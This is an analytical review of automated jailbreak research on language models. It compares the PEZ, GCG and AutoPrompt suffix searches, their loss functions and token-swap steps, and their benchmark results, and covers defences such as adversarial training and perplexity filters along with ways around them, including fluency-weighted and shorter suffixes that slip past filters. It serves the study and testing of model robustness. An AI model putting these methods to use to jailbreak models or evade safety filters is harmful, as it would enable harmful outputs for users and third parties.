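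There appears to be no published test of PEZ or a similar optimiser on a commercial image service as it operated in 2026. OpenAI does not say that it used such a search to produce its test prompts, so its figures cannot be treated as results of such a test. Outside testers have found weaknesses by simpler means. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes an investigation in which small changes to a harmless prompt led ChatGPT's image generator to produce violent and sexualised pictures that the altered prompts did not explicitly request.

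## The 2023 test on chat models, where PEZ failed and GCG succeeded

In early 2023, nobody had shown that an automatic search could reliably find adversarial prompts for a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, but not PEZ. ARCA uses gradients to swap one token at a time, and GBDA optimises a probability for every possible token at each position. Both could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message. An attack succeeded if the model produced a given toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

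| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Vicuna was the only one of the three models trained to avoid toxic output. Its low rates could mean that this training works, or that the two searches are too weak to find adversarial prompts that exist.

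To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions on GPT-2. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it close the bracket instead. They put as many as a million random token sequences in front of snippets from Wikipedia and recorded the rarest continuation. ARCA and GBDA then searched for a sequence that produced it. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the problem required, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. The failures on Vicuna are therefore weak evidence about Vicuna itself, because both methods also miss most solutions on a much easier model.

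The same researchers also attacked four chat models that accept pictures, and every attack succeeded. Such a model converts a picture into vectors that it processes alongside the token embeddings, so changing the pixels is similar to adjusting a soft prompt. The researchers conjectured that a better search over text would also succeed. The success of GCG confirmed this a month later. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both projects.

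### The target string

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for an adversarial suffix. Their target string is the start of an affirmative answer, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. For a target of H tokens y₁ to y_H, the usual negative log-probability becomes a sum:

L(suffix) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | request, suffix) = −Σ log p(y_h | request, suffix, y₁, …, y_{h−1})

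The sum has one term for each target token, computed as if the model had already produced the earlier target tokens. One run of the model gives all the terms, because the target is known in advance.

A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign the chosen one a lower probability than others. Such a target would also tie the suffix to a single request, while Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that work on many. A target of just the word "Sure" would be too general, since a suffix could reach it by instructing the model to ignore the request and tell a joke. Restating the request in the target makes this shortcut much less effective.

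Carlini and colleagues had observed that a model usually continues with toxic text once it starts, but they found exceptions. In one case, Vicuna produced an insult and then added that it was only joking.

### Estimating and measuring token swaps

PEZ and GCG can minimise the same loss and both need its gradient, but they differ in how they turn the gradient into new tokens. GCG's approach goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which made a news classifier fail by changing a few characters. In one example, changing a single letter switched the classifier's label for an article about a South African township from world news to science and technology.

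Suppose the token at position i is v, with embedding e_v, and the gradient of the loss at that position is g_i. HotFlip's estimate of the effect of replacing v with w is

L(with w) − L(with v) ≈ (e_w − e_v) · g_i

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. Multiplying the gradients from a single backward pass by the embedding matrix gives an estimate for all 640,000 possible swaps in a 20-token prompt, without running the model again. The e_v term contributes the same amount to every candidate for a given position, so it can be ignored when comparing them.

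The estimate can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example of flipping tokens, where the slope at token 0 wrongly indicates that token 1 is better. The formula also has no penalty for distance, so a faraway token can get an excellent estimate even though the slope at v is a poor guide to the loss that far away. PEZ is less prone to this problem if its learning rate is moderate, because the soft prompt drifts gradually and projects to nearby tokens. But PEZ adopts new tokens without first checking whether they help.

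Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. They wanted to discover what language models know, for instance by finding a few tokens that make a model classify film reviews. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the prompt, runs the model with each of the k tokens that have the best estimates there, and keeps the token with the best measured result. For the film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried k = 10 and k = 100. They computed the gradient on one batch of examples and measured the candidates on another, so that a token was less likely to be chosen just because it suited one batch.

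Wen and colleagues considered these extra runs too expensive, and PEZ does without them. GCG keeps them and spreads them over the whole prompt. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, each step had four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions with one forward and one backward pass.
2. List the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
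4. Run the model on all 512 resulting prompts and continue from the one with the lowest loss.

GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of the 640,000 possible swaps, but it computes the exact loss of the prompt it accepts. The published algorithm doesn't compare the best candidate with the current prompt, so the loss can rise if all 512 candidates are worse. As with PEZ, it helps to record the best prompt of the run.

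| | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that can change in one step | all 20 | 1, at a position chosen beforehand | 1, at any position |
| How it picks the new token | nearest embedding to the soft prompt | lowest measured loss | lowest measured loss |
| Loss measured before accepting | no | yes | yes |
| Carried over to the next step | soft prompt | hard prompt | hard prompt |

PEZ can change all the tokens at once, which lets it move further from the current prompt in each step, but the changes can interfere with one another. GCG changes one token at a time, so a change to another token can't cancel an improvement it has measured.

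### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues tested four methods on two open chat models with about seven billion parameters, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They wrote a new set of test cases, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, which they call behaviours. Every method optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps.

For the strings, the 20 tokens formed the user's entire message, and the model had to reproduce the string exactly. The strings were 3 to 44 tokens long and averaged 16. For the behaviours, the tokens formed a suffix to the request, and an attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours. In a third test, they optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours together and tried it on 100 others. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

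| Method | Model | Exact strings | Single behaviours | Shared suffix, 25 training behaviours | Shared suffix, 100 new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Vicuna | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| PEZ | Vicuna | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GBDA | Llama-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | Llama-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | Llama-2 | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
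| GCG | Llama-2 | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The exact-string test gives the clearest comparison because nobody has to judge the output. PEZ got the models to produce none of the 200 strings, while GCG got 88 from Vicuna and 57 from Llama-2.

PEZ's best result was 11% on single behaviours with Vicuna. The results don't include a baseline without a suffix, so some of these 11 requests may have worked on their own. PEZ's shared suffix worked on one of its 25 training behaviours and three of the 100 new ones, also too few to show that it had any effect.

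AutoPrompt came close to GCG on Vicuna's behaviours but fell far behind on the exact strings. It is easy to make Vicuna start an affirmative answer, and many suffixes probably do so. Far fewer prompts will make a model reproduce a particular 16-token string, so a search has to be more precise to find one.

On Llama-2, GCG surprisingly did better with one shared suffix than with a separate suffix for each request. The separate suffixes worked on 56% of requests, while a single suffix optimised for 25 requests worked on 88% of them and on 84% of new ones. A possible explanation is that a suffix for one request can produce the target string without leading the model on to a real answer, whereas a suffix that has to work on 25 requests is more likely to make the model comply more generally. But the 88% and 84% come from one suffix, so luck may have played a part. AutoPrompt shows the opposite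 pattern, with 45% for separate suffixes and 36% for the shared one.

### How close PEZ came to the exact strings

A success rate of 0% doesn't show how close PEZ came to succeeding. The losses on the exact strings help to answer this, but Zou and colleagues don't say whether the reported values are sums over the target's tokens, as in their definition of the loss, or averages per token.

The success rates make it very unlikely that the reported losses are sums over the tokens in each string. If the model gives a whole string a probability above 0.5, every token in it must also have a probability above 0.5 given the tokens before it, so a model that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the string. A failed string must therefore have a total loss of at least −log 0.5, or about 0.69. AutoPrompt failed on 75 of Vicuna's 100 strings, so its average total loss would have to be at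 least 0.75 × 0.69 ≈ 0.52, but the reported loss is 0.5. Even allowing for rounding, this would require nearly every failure to have a probability just under 0.5 and nearly every success to have a probability close to 1. GCG's result on Llama-2 would require the same coincidence, with a minimum of 0.298 and a reported loss of 0.3.

If the losses are averages per token, a loss of 2.3 means a typical probability of e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10 per token. A string of average length, 16 tokens, would then have a probability of about 0.10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁶.

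| Method | Model | Loss | Probability per token | Probability of a 16-token string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Vicuna | 2.3 | 0.10 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.0003 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| PEZ | Llama-2 | 4.5 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| AutoPrompt | Llama-2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| GCG | Llama-2 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.008 |

PEZ was therefore far from succeeding. The probabilities are rough because the losses have only one decimal place. GCG's loss of 0.1 on Vicuna could correspond to any string probability between about 0.09 and 0.45. Averaging also hides large differences between strings. On Llama-2, GCG reproduced 57% of the strings even though its average loss corresponds to a probability below 1%, presumably because the failures had much higher losses than the successes.

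### Method or budget

All four methods ran for 500 steps, but a step of GCG involves far more work than a step of PEZ. Zou and colleagues ran PEZ on 16 random starting prompts at once and kept the best result. Each prompt needed one forward and one backward pass per step:

PEZ: 16 prompts × 500 steps = 8,000 evaluations with gradients

GCG: 512 candidates × 500 steps = 256,000 evaluations, plus 500 gradients

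GCG evaluated 32 times as many prompts as PEZ but used about 11 to 16 times as much computation. Each of PEZ's 8,000 evaluations includes a backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as one or two forward passes when the model's weights are fixed. PEZ's evaluations therefore equal 16,000 to 24,000 forward passes.

PEZ also ran for far fewer steps than the 3,000 to 5,000 its developers used in their main experiments. Running it 16 times in parallel doesn't make up for this, because no run continues from where another stopped. Zou and colleagues chose the best of the 16 "upon completion". If they compared only the final prompts, they may have missed better ones earlier in the runs, since PEZ can keep switching between tokens until the end.

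Budget can't be the whole explanation, because AutoPrompt had the same number of steps and evaluations as GCG yet produced only 25% of the exact strings on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. Zou and colleagues attribute GCG's lead to its search over all positions. Fixing the position in advance wastes a step whenever that position has no good replacement.

Even with an equal budget, AutoPrompt may have tested fewer different candidates than GCG. It had a shortlist of 256 tokens for its one position, so it could try at most 256 different swaps per step. If it drew 512 at random from that list, as GCG does from its own, it would have tested about 221 different swaps on average, compared with about 487 for GCG. Some of GCG's lead may therefore come from testing more candidates rather than from testing them in better positions.

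A later experiment suggests that GCG also depends heavily on its budget. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 100 steps with 64 candidates per step, or 6,400 evaluations, fewer than PEZ had in 2023. By the first author's labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of the 520 AdvBench behaviours, compared with 56% in Zou and colleagues' test of single behaviours. The rate was only 6.7% even under the most lenient of eight automatic evaluators, so stricter judging doesn't explain the drop.

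PEZ succeeded on 0 of 100 behaviours on Llama-2, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%. At a small budget, PEZ and GCG may therefore have similar success rates on this model. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in other ways too, but it means that the gap between 0% and 56% can't be credited to the update rule alone.

The evidence for a real difference between the methods is stronger for the exact strings. AutoPrompt's result shows that a large budget is not sufficient there, and PEZ's losses were still far too high. On image prompts, where GCG had no advantage over PEZ, a prompt only has to point in roughly the right direction, so several misplaced tokens may do little harm. When the target is an exact string, one bad token in the prompt can spoil an output that was nearly right, so a search that changes many tokens without checking the result seems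 poorly suited to the task.

A direct test would give PEZ as much computation as GCG, for example by running the 16 prompts for 5,000 to 8,000 steps, but Zou and colleagues did not include one. Their results show that PEZ with 500 steps is a poor attack on these two models, but not how much better it would do with more steps.

### Why later figures for GCG vary so much

Later papers often quote GCG's 88% success rate on Llama-2 as its standard result, but others have measured much lower rates. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published figures for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. It suggests that the differences likely come from the randomness of the search.

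Randomness alone is a weak explanation for the range when every request has its own suffix. With 100 separate searches and a true rate of 56%, the measured rate would have a standard error of only about five points. Randomness matters more for a shared suffix, because a single search determines the result for all the requests. The 88% comes from a shared suffix and covers only the 25 behaviours used in the search. Zou and colleagues report 56% for single behaviours, so part of the range comes from comparing different tests.

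The system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the conversation, is another source of variation. Meta originally supplied one for Llama-2 that told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest. *AttnGCG* (2024) reports that models with this prompt were harder to attack and that the search took more steps, but its main experiments left the prompt out. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) kept it in throughout, although Meta had by then withdrawn it because it made models refuse too many harmless requests. That study ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps, depending on the difficulty of the task.

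Implementations of GCG also differ. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used suffixes of at most 10 tokens and stopped a search after 100 steps without a better candidate. On two newer models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their version of GCG did about as well as the direct request. They acknowledge that early stopping may have weakened the attack slightly, and think developers have probably also trained newer models to resist GCG.

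The choice of judge can change the result more than any of these settings. A common shortcut is to count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For GCG on Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate was 68.7% by the refusal list and 39.9% by GPT-4o. On the much larger GPT-OSS-20B, it was only 4.0% by GPT-4o. The paper concludes that larger models are more robust, but its attacks used 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the 2023 budget, and a larger model may simply need a longer search.

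A response can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. Across 1,040 GCG responses from two models, 27 passed the refusal-phrase check although the human annotator had rejected them, and 7 of the 48 she had accepted failed it. Her labels are one person's judgments and are also open to dispute, particularly for requests such as fake news, where she had to decide whether the text could plausibly cause harm.

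When a language model judges whether an attack succeeded, the measured success rate can depend on which model is the judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, had a success rate on Qwen2-7B-Instruct of 6% when a Qwen model was the judge and 88% when a Gemma model was. The experimenters reran the attack for each judge, and the judge also guided the attack, so the difference reflects both the prompts found and the way the judge scored them.

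## PEZ against nineteen open chat models and against defences

The 2023 comparison left open whether PEZ had any effect on Vicuna, because Zou and colleagues did not report how many requests succeeded without a suffix. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) supplied that baseline for a much wider range of models. HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests, called behaviours, with a fixed procedure for attacking models and judging their answers. Its developers, who included Andy Zou and Zifan Wang from the GCG project, compared 18 attack methods and 33 models.

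PEZ ran on 19 of the 33 models. It needs gradients, which ruled out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and four models were included only for the requests with pictures. Two large open models, Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B, also have no PEZ results. The 19 are open models from 2024 or earlier, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about chat models in use in 2026.

### How HarmBench measures success

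Of the 510 behaviours, 110 include a picture. The other 400 are 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, and 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage that the answer has to use. One contextual request supplies a profile of a voter and asks for a personalised email with a false claim about ballot stuffing. The developers count only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, the set used in the 2023 comparison, after merging duplicates.

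A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B judges the answers, except for copyright requests, where a program checks for overlap with the protected text. To separate willingness from ability, an answer counts as a success if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the code it writes has errors. On a set of hand-labelled answers, the judge matched the labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the refusal-phrase check used with AdvBench.

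Mazeika and colleagues also fixed answer length at 512 tokens. They had found that this setting alone could change a success rate by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching checks.

HarmBench used the version of PEZ that Zou and colleagues had adapted to optimise a suffix, so its results do not show how PEZ would perform in a different set-up. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) again gave PEZ 20 tokens and 500 steps, to compare it fairly with GCG. However, the 2023 test showed that equal step counts do not mean equal amounts of computation.

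### PEZ compared with the direct request

Over the 19 models, the average ASR was 29.0% for PEZ, 29.4% for the direct request and 54.3% for GCG, so adding a PEZ suffix did no better on average than simply asking. HarmBench's summary row lists a lower average for the direct request, 25.3%, but that covers 29 models, including the closed ones, most of which refuse more often.

The result varies with the type of request:

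| Behaviours | Direct request (%) | PEZ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Contextual | 52.8 | 47.6 |
| Copyright | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| All text behaviours | 29.4 | 29.0 |

These are averages over the 19 models. The copyright figures are recalculated from the individual models' scores, because one published summary row gives PEZ an average of 28.2% on copyright requests, although its highest score on any model was 11.4%.

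PEZ's success rates on standard behaviours are multiples of 0.1 percentage points, while those for GCG and the direct request are multiples of 0.5. With 200 behaviours, this suggests that PEZ produced five suffixes per behaviour and that each rate is the average over all five. An attacker who could try all five and keep the best would succeed more often than the table shows.

But repeated attempts also help the direct request. HarmBench takes a single answer from each model, generated by always picking the most probable next token. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request with some randomness. The success rate was 50% with a language model as the judge and 100% with keyword matching. A fair test of PEZ would therefore give the direct request as many attempts as the suffixes get.

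### Large differences between models

PEZ did better than the direct request on some models and worse on others, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the results on the 200 standard behaviours, in per cent, ordered by how much PEZ added to the direct request. R2D2 is a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG.

| Model | Direct request | PEZ | Difference | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
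| Koala 13B | 29.5 | 61.9 | +32.4 | 83.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 | 37.6 | +23.6 | 80.5 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.5 | 26.0 | +13.5 | 87.0 |
| Koala 7B | 49.5 | 61.2 | +11.7 | 82.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 57.0 | +11.0 | 88.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0 | 45.1 | +4.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 9.5 | +2.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 28.0 |
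| R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 18.2 | −3.3 | 90.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 79.6 | −3.4 | 90.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 9.8 | −3.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 5.8 | −3.7 | 83.5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 50.5 | 42.7 | −7.8 | 85.5 |
| Starling 7B | 65.0 | 56.7 | −8.3 | 89.0 |
| Orca 2 13B | 44.0 | 34.9 | −9.1 | 58.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74.0 | 64.9 | −9.1 | 75.0 |

PEZ did better than the direct request on seven models and worse on ten. With 200 behaviours, a difference of three or four points, as on the two Vicuna models, could easily be due to chance. The gains on Koala 13B and Baichuan 2 7B are more than five standard errors, too large to be due to chance. Without the four Koala and Baichuan models, PEZ would average 28.3% on standard behaviours, compared with 30.4% for the direct request.

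The gains may arise because almost any odd text after a request disrupts these models' refusals, whether or not a search has optimised it. If so, quite different searches should have similar results, and two other weak methods also did well on these models. GBDA reached 71.7% on Koala 13B and 33.6% on Baichuan 2 7B. UAT, which replaces each token once using HotFlip's linear estimate, reached 75.5% and 30.5% on the same two models. Baichuan 2 13B fits this explanation less well. UAT scored 66.0% there and PEZ only 26.0%, so the choice of tokens must matter on that model.

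Alternatively, PEZ's gradients may be more useful on Koala and Baichuan. The GCG results give this little support, because GCG did about as well on Vicuna 13B (87.0%) as on Koala 13B (83.0%). HarmBench has no random-suffix baseline, so both explanations remain conjecture. In the image-filter tests, random tokens inserted into a prompt did about as well as PEZ, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

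The losses may have a simpler cause. SOLAR and Starling already comply with most direct requests, so a suffix can do little to raise the success rate and may interfere with the task. The losses would be larger on contextual requests because the model also has to follow a longer passage. On Orca 2 13B, PEZ lowered the success rate on these requests from 83.0% to 69.2%. This explanation is also a guess, and confirming it would require a detailed comparison of the answers.

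Llama 2 refused nearly everything in both conditions. HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within a model family, but large differences between families, which it attributes to training data and methods. Tan and colleagues concluded the opposite, partly from comparisons between families, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B with Llama-3.2-1B, where training could matter more than size.

### Training a model to resist suffixes

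Adversarial training adds attacks, paired with the desired response, to a model's training data. Here the desired response is a refusal. In an early attempt with chat models, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023) mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but GCG suffixes still worked on 95 to 96% of requests.

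They did not train on optimised suffixes because a single one could take hours to produce. They cite PEZ as a faster optimiser but consider such methods too weak to attack models that generate text. All six developers of PEZ took part in this study, so the criticism comes from people with reason to defend the method.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) with HarmBench. It makes training against GCG computationally feasible by reusing suffixes. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

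The loss for the weights has three parts:

L = −log(1 − p(target | x)) − log p(refusal | x) + L_chat

Here x is an attack prompt, the target is the affirmative opening that GCG optimizes for, and L_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. The first term is large only when the attack is close to working: it is 2.30 if the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The second term rewards a fixed refusal, and the third keeps the model useful for other tasks.

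Training took 16 hours on eight graphics cards, or 128 card-hours. A full GCG search took about 20 minutes per prompt on one card, so running one for each of the 4,000 prompts drawn during training would have taken about 1,300 card-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues compare the result with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but was not trained to avoid harmful answers. The table shows the ASR on all text behaviours, in per cent. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target model's responses. Stochastic few-shot also uses a language model to write new requests, with earlier ones as examples.

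| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65.8 | 14.2 |
| PEZ | 62.5 | 2.9 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

PEZ did slightly worse than the direct request on Zephyr, so its fall from 62.5% there to 2.9% on R2D2 does not show that R2D2 stopped a working attack. On R2D2, direct requests succeeded 14.2% of the time, and adding a PEZ suffix cut this to 2.9%. For contextual requests, the suffix cut the rate from 48.0% to 11.2%.

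The training apparently taught R2D2 to refuse requests that end in gibberish. This would explain why rewritten requests, which contain no gibberish, still work so often. The published results do not show whether R2D2 would also refuse a harmless request that ends in a few stray characters. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a chat model of the same size from the same family.

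### Perplexity filters

A filter can also look for gibberish before the prompt reaches the model. It uses a language model to compute the perplexity of the prompt's n tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The filter blocks the prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. If every token has a probability of 0.1 given the text before it, the perplexity is 10.

Suppose that a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and a suffix adds 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 316, because perplexity averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. The prompt would pass a filter with a threshold of 1,000, which *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) used with GPT-2. A longer request of similar tokens would lower the perplexity further.

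The remedy is to measure short stretches of the prompt separately and use the highest value. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives this dilution as its reason for using a sliding window. The table applies a 10-token window to the invented example:

| Prompt | Whole prompt | Highest window |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token request | 10 | 10 |
| 20-token request with gibberish suffix | 316 | 10,000 |
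| 180-token request with gibberish suffix | 20 | 10,000 |
| 40-token fluent rewrite of the request | 10 | 10 |

The last row shows the method's limit. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the request is harmful.

Jain and colleagues tested the simple and windowed perplexity filters on GCG suffixes with five open chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. At most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed the simple filter, and none passed the windowed one.

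The filters also raised many false alarms. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, the simple filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a maximum of 16% for Guanaco. If one prompt in 1,000 carried an adversarial suffix, a false-alarm rate of 8.9% would mean about 89 ordinary prompts flagged for every attack. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject so many harmless requests, and suggest using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

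PEZ's suffixes would probably trigger such a filter too, because the loss for the target string does not reward fluent text. PEZ's optional fluency term does, and Jain and colleagues added a similar term, weighted by α, to GCG's loss.

As α rose, more prompts passed the filter but fewer produced a harmful answer. At α = 0.1, nearly all passed the simple filter, but the attack was hardly better than sending the request alone.

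Shorter suffixes were harder to catch. With α = 0.1, ten-token suffixes worked in 52% of cases and passed the windowed filter in 32%. If success and detection were independent, about 17% would both work and pass the filter, compared with 5% for 20-token suffixes and 9% for five-token ones. The real shares may be lower, since the most fluent suffixes may also be the least effective. Even so, a filter tested only on standard 20-token suffixes can look safer than it is.

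### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A paraphrasing defence asks another language model to rewrite every prompt. The rewrite should keep the meaning of an ordinary request and lose the exact tokens that an adversarial suffix depends on. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and measured the ASR of GCG on three models, in per cent:

| Model | GCG | GCG after paraphrasing | No attack |
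|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. Alpaca complied with nearly every request anyway, and its small drop came from GPT-3.5 refusing to rewrite some of them. Vicuna's rate without an attack was 5%, compared with PEZ's 11% from 2023. If the two studies are comparable, this difference of six requests in 100 could be due to chance.

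Paraphrasing made the answers to harmless instructions worse, by about 10% overall and 15% for Guanaco. An attacker who knows the paraphraser's weights can also optimise a prompt that makes the paraphraser reproduce the adversarial tokens. Jain and colleagues did this for a ten-token string, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser. They expect the attack to be much harder when the attacker has no access to the paraphraser.

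Retokenising is a milder change that keeps the text but splits it into different tokens. For example, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". This may break an optimised suffix, which relies on particular tokens. Models can still process ordinary text split this way because their training data includes enough misspelled and broken words.

The method randomly blocks the tokeniser from joining some fragments. When it blocked 40% of the joins, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But the success rate of harmful requests without any suffix rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that the models learned to refuse harmful requests only when they are tokenised in the usual way. The increases are small but consistent with the idea that some of PEZ's gains on Koala and Baichuan came from unusual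 input alone.

On Falcon-7B with normal tokenisation, 70% of requests succeeded with a GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, slightly fewer than the 78% that succeeded without a suffix.

### Weak optimisers as protection

Attackers of image classifiers have repeatedly defeated detectors and preprocessing by including these defences in the search. Jain and colleagues expected the same for text, but found that GCG could not produce a suffix that was both fluent and effective. They conclude that the weakness of text optimisers protects language models. A search over a few tokens has far less freedom to satisfy two goals at once than a search over pixels, which can move in many small steps.

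The amount of computation an attack needs also helps protect models. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, and they propose judging a defence partly by how much more computation it forces an attacker to use. PEZ needs much less computation than GCG, but on most of the models in HarmBench its suffixes worked no better than the direct request, so the saving is of little use to an attacker.

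This protection lasts only until someone finds a better optimiser, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't cover attacks that need no optimiser, since a person or a language model can rewrite a request in fluent text. A weak optimiser also can't give defenders strong examples for adversarial training.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Perplexity filters still work against gibberish, and with far fewer false alarms than in 2023. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a perplexity filter with a 10-token window against attacks on HarmBench requests, setting the threshold to flag only 0.5% of harmless prompts. The filter reduced the success rates of GCG and GBDA to near zero on all the open models tested. GBDA is the closer comparison for PEZ because the two had similar average success rates in HarmBench. *LatentBreak*'s own attack, which replaces words instead of adding a suffix, kept a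 substantial success rate.

Other tests confirm that the filter does nothing against fluent prompts:

- *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. None exceeded any of the thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded.
- *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports success rates of 96 to 98% on three reasoning models, with and without the filter. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt, lowered them but left all three above 75%.
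- *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) found that PAIR succeeded on 57% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-7B, and that a perplexity filter left this figure unchanged.

The filter was designed for a different kind of attack, so these results are consistent with its good results against GCG. But they mean that an operator cannot rely on the filter alone.

Jain and colleagues' warning about better optimisers has also started to come true. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) measure each candidate as GCG does, but use a second language model to propose only plausible words. They report that their attack succeeds more often than those they compared it with, and that both perplexity filters and safety classifiers detect it less often. Fluency and effectiveness therefore conflict less than they seemed to in 2023, when the search had to choose from the whole vocabulary.

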